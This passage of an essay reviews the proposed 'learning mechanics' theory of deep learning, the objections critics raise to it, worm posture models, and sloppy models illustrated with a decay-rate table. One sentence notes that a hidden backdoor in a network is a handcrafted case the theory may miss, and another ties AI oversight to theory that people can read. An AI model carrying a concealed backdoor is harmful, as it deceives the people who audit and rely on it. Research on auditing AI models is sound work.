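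Simon and colleagues make the most general case for simplified models. They think a theory of deep learning is emerging that will resemble mechanics in physics, and they call it learning mechanics. It would describe training, internal representations and performance through a few measurable quantities. They argue that networks are unusually well suited to such a theory because researchers can record every weight and gradient and rerun any experiment, so the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information.

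They offer five kinds of evidence, including solvable models (such as the deep linear network), limits (such as infinite width), and simple laws that experimenters have found in real networks. For example, near the end of training, a classifier's internal states often cluster tightly around one point per class, and these points are equally far apart.

The fourth kind of evidence concerns hyperparameters. If an engineer doubles the learning rate and the batch size and halves the number of steps, training often follows nearly the same path. Simon and colleagues compare such results to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent, although they can't calculate the turbulent flow itself. Their last kind of evidence is behaviour shared by very different networks, such as the matching image generators.

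These results vary greatly in strength as evidence. A solvable model is evidence about real networks only if its results carry over to them. Shared behaviour depends partly on how people measure it, as the corrected comparisons of representations showed. The laws and the hyperparameter rules are stronger evidence because people can check them directly on the networks they care about.

Simon and colleagues also want theorists to state where the theory stops working, as physicists do when they teach a theory's limits along with its equations. Their own Discretization Hypothesis, that finite networks are approximations of infinite ones, is falsifiable. It implies that being finite should generally make a network perform worse, in exchange for saving data, time or memory. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

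The theory's proponents expect it to break down for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks. That is a reasonable limitation for a theory of ordinary training, but a hidden backdoor is also a handcrafted special case, so the theory may not apply to it.

One criticism is that decades of work should have produced a theory by now. Proponents of learning mechanics reply that large networks are recent, that far more people now study them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another criticism is that solvable models are too primitive to explain language models. Proponents reply that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and expect to also need a psychology of networks that studies capabilities and personality.

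Some sceptics also say that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, and that progress will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone. They add that overseeing AI systems will require a theory that people can read. This last reason is the strongest because it holds whether people or AI discover the theory.

### How critics answered

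A sympathetic reviewer of this programme thought it showed that some theory will exist, but not that the theory will be broad or useful. The reviewer thought the field had mostly produced more theory about known phenomena, with hyperparameter transfer as the notable exception. The programme also isn't meant to find the algorithm inside any particular network, so it can't be used to audit one. Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit when they leave such questions to what they call "biology", but it makes the title *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* sound more ambitious than the plan.

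In the discussion that followed, a defender compared deep learning theory to early twentieth-century physics, which might have looked useless to anyone who wanted to know whether the sun would explode. The reviewer replied that physicists already knew a lot about the sun by the 1930s. Spectral lines had revealed that it consists of hydrogen and helium. Physicists also knew that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than one helium nucleus, which suggested where the sun's energy comes from. Astronomers had also measured how a star's brightness depends on its mass. The reviewer argued that scaling laws are comparable to this relationship between brightness and mass, but that deep learning theory has only very rudimentary counterparts to the other two discoveries.

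The reviewer drew a comparison with Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the nineteenth century that the sun was about 20 million years old. Geological and biological evidence pointed to a much greater age. Kelvin didn't know about nuclear reactions, and more work on classical physics would not have corrected his figure.

Each side chose the period of physics that suited its argument, so neither comparison can show whether deep learning theory will succeed. But going through the comparison item by item, as Hesse's columns require, produced a definite list of what is missing. The reviewer supports more theory research, and asks that proponents of a new approach either name the insight that separates it from earlier failures or produce interesting experimental results.

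### Worms and sloppy models

Biology offers some evidence that simple models of complicated systems can predict well. Bauer and colleagues describe work on the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose posture varies mostly along four directions, even in many mutants. A model with seven dimensions describes how its posture changes as it searches for food. When researchers added bacteria to the worm's surroundings, six more dimensions appeared, and a suitable mutation removed them. This response to interventions is better evidence than a good fit.

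The behavior of other animals may be less simple. Long recordings of walking flies show patterns that don't fit a low-dimensional model, perhaps because the flies' internal states change over time.

One explanation of why simple models work is that many systems are "sloppy", which means that large changes to some combinations of their parameters barely affect what the system does. Suppose one unit each of two substances decays at rates of 1.0 and 1.2 per hour, and we can measure only the total:

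$$y(t) = e^{-k_1 t} + e^{-k_2 t}$$

| Rates per hour | Total left after one hour |
|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.669 |
| 1.1 and 1.1 | 0.666 |
| 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.605 |

Raising both rates by 0.1 lowers the total by almost 10%, but raising one and lowering the other changes it by only 0.5%. The Hessian of the squared error, summed over the whole decay, has one eigenvalue about 170 times as large as the other. A model with a single average rate would therefore predict the total almost as well as the true two-rate model. In larger systems, the eigenvalues can span several powers of ten. Bauer and colleagues report this for a model of gene regulation, and suggest that this spread is consistent with the wide variety of regulatory arrangements that work in living cells.

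Neural networks also have Hessians of this kind, so a few combinations of weights plausibly determine most of a trained network's average performance. The flat directions can still matter during training, since networks have learned without using the sharp ones.

Whether a direction is sloppy also depends on what people measure. A network's average loss covers many kinds of input, so a change that barely affects the average can greatly change the loss on one kind. Similarly, if only the substance that decays at 1.0 per hour is toxic, replacing both rates with 1.1 underestimates how much of it remains after an hour by almost 10%, although the predicted total for both substances is nearly right.
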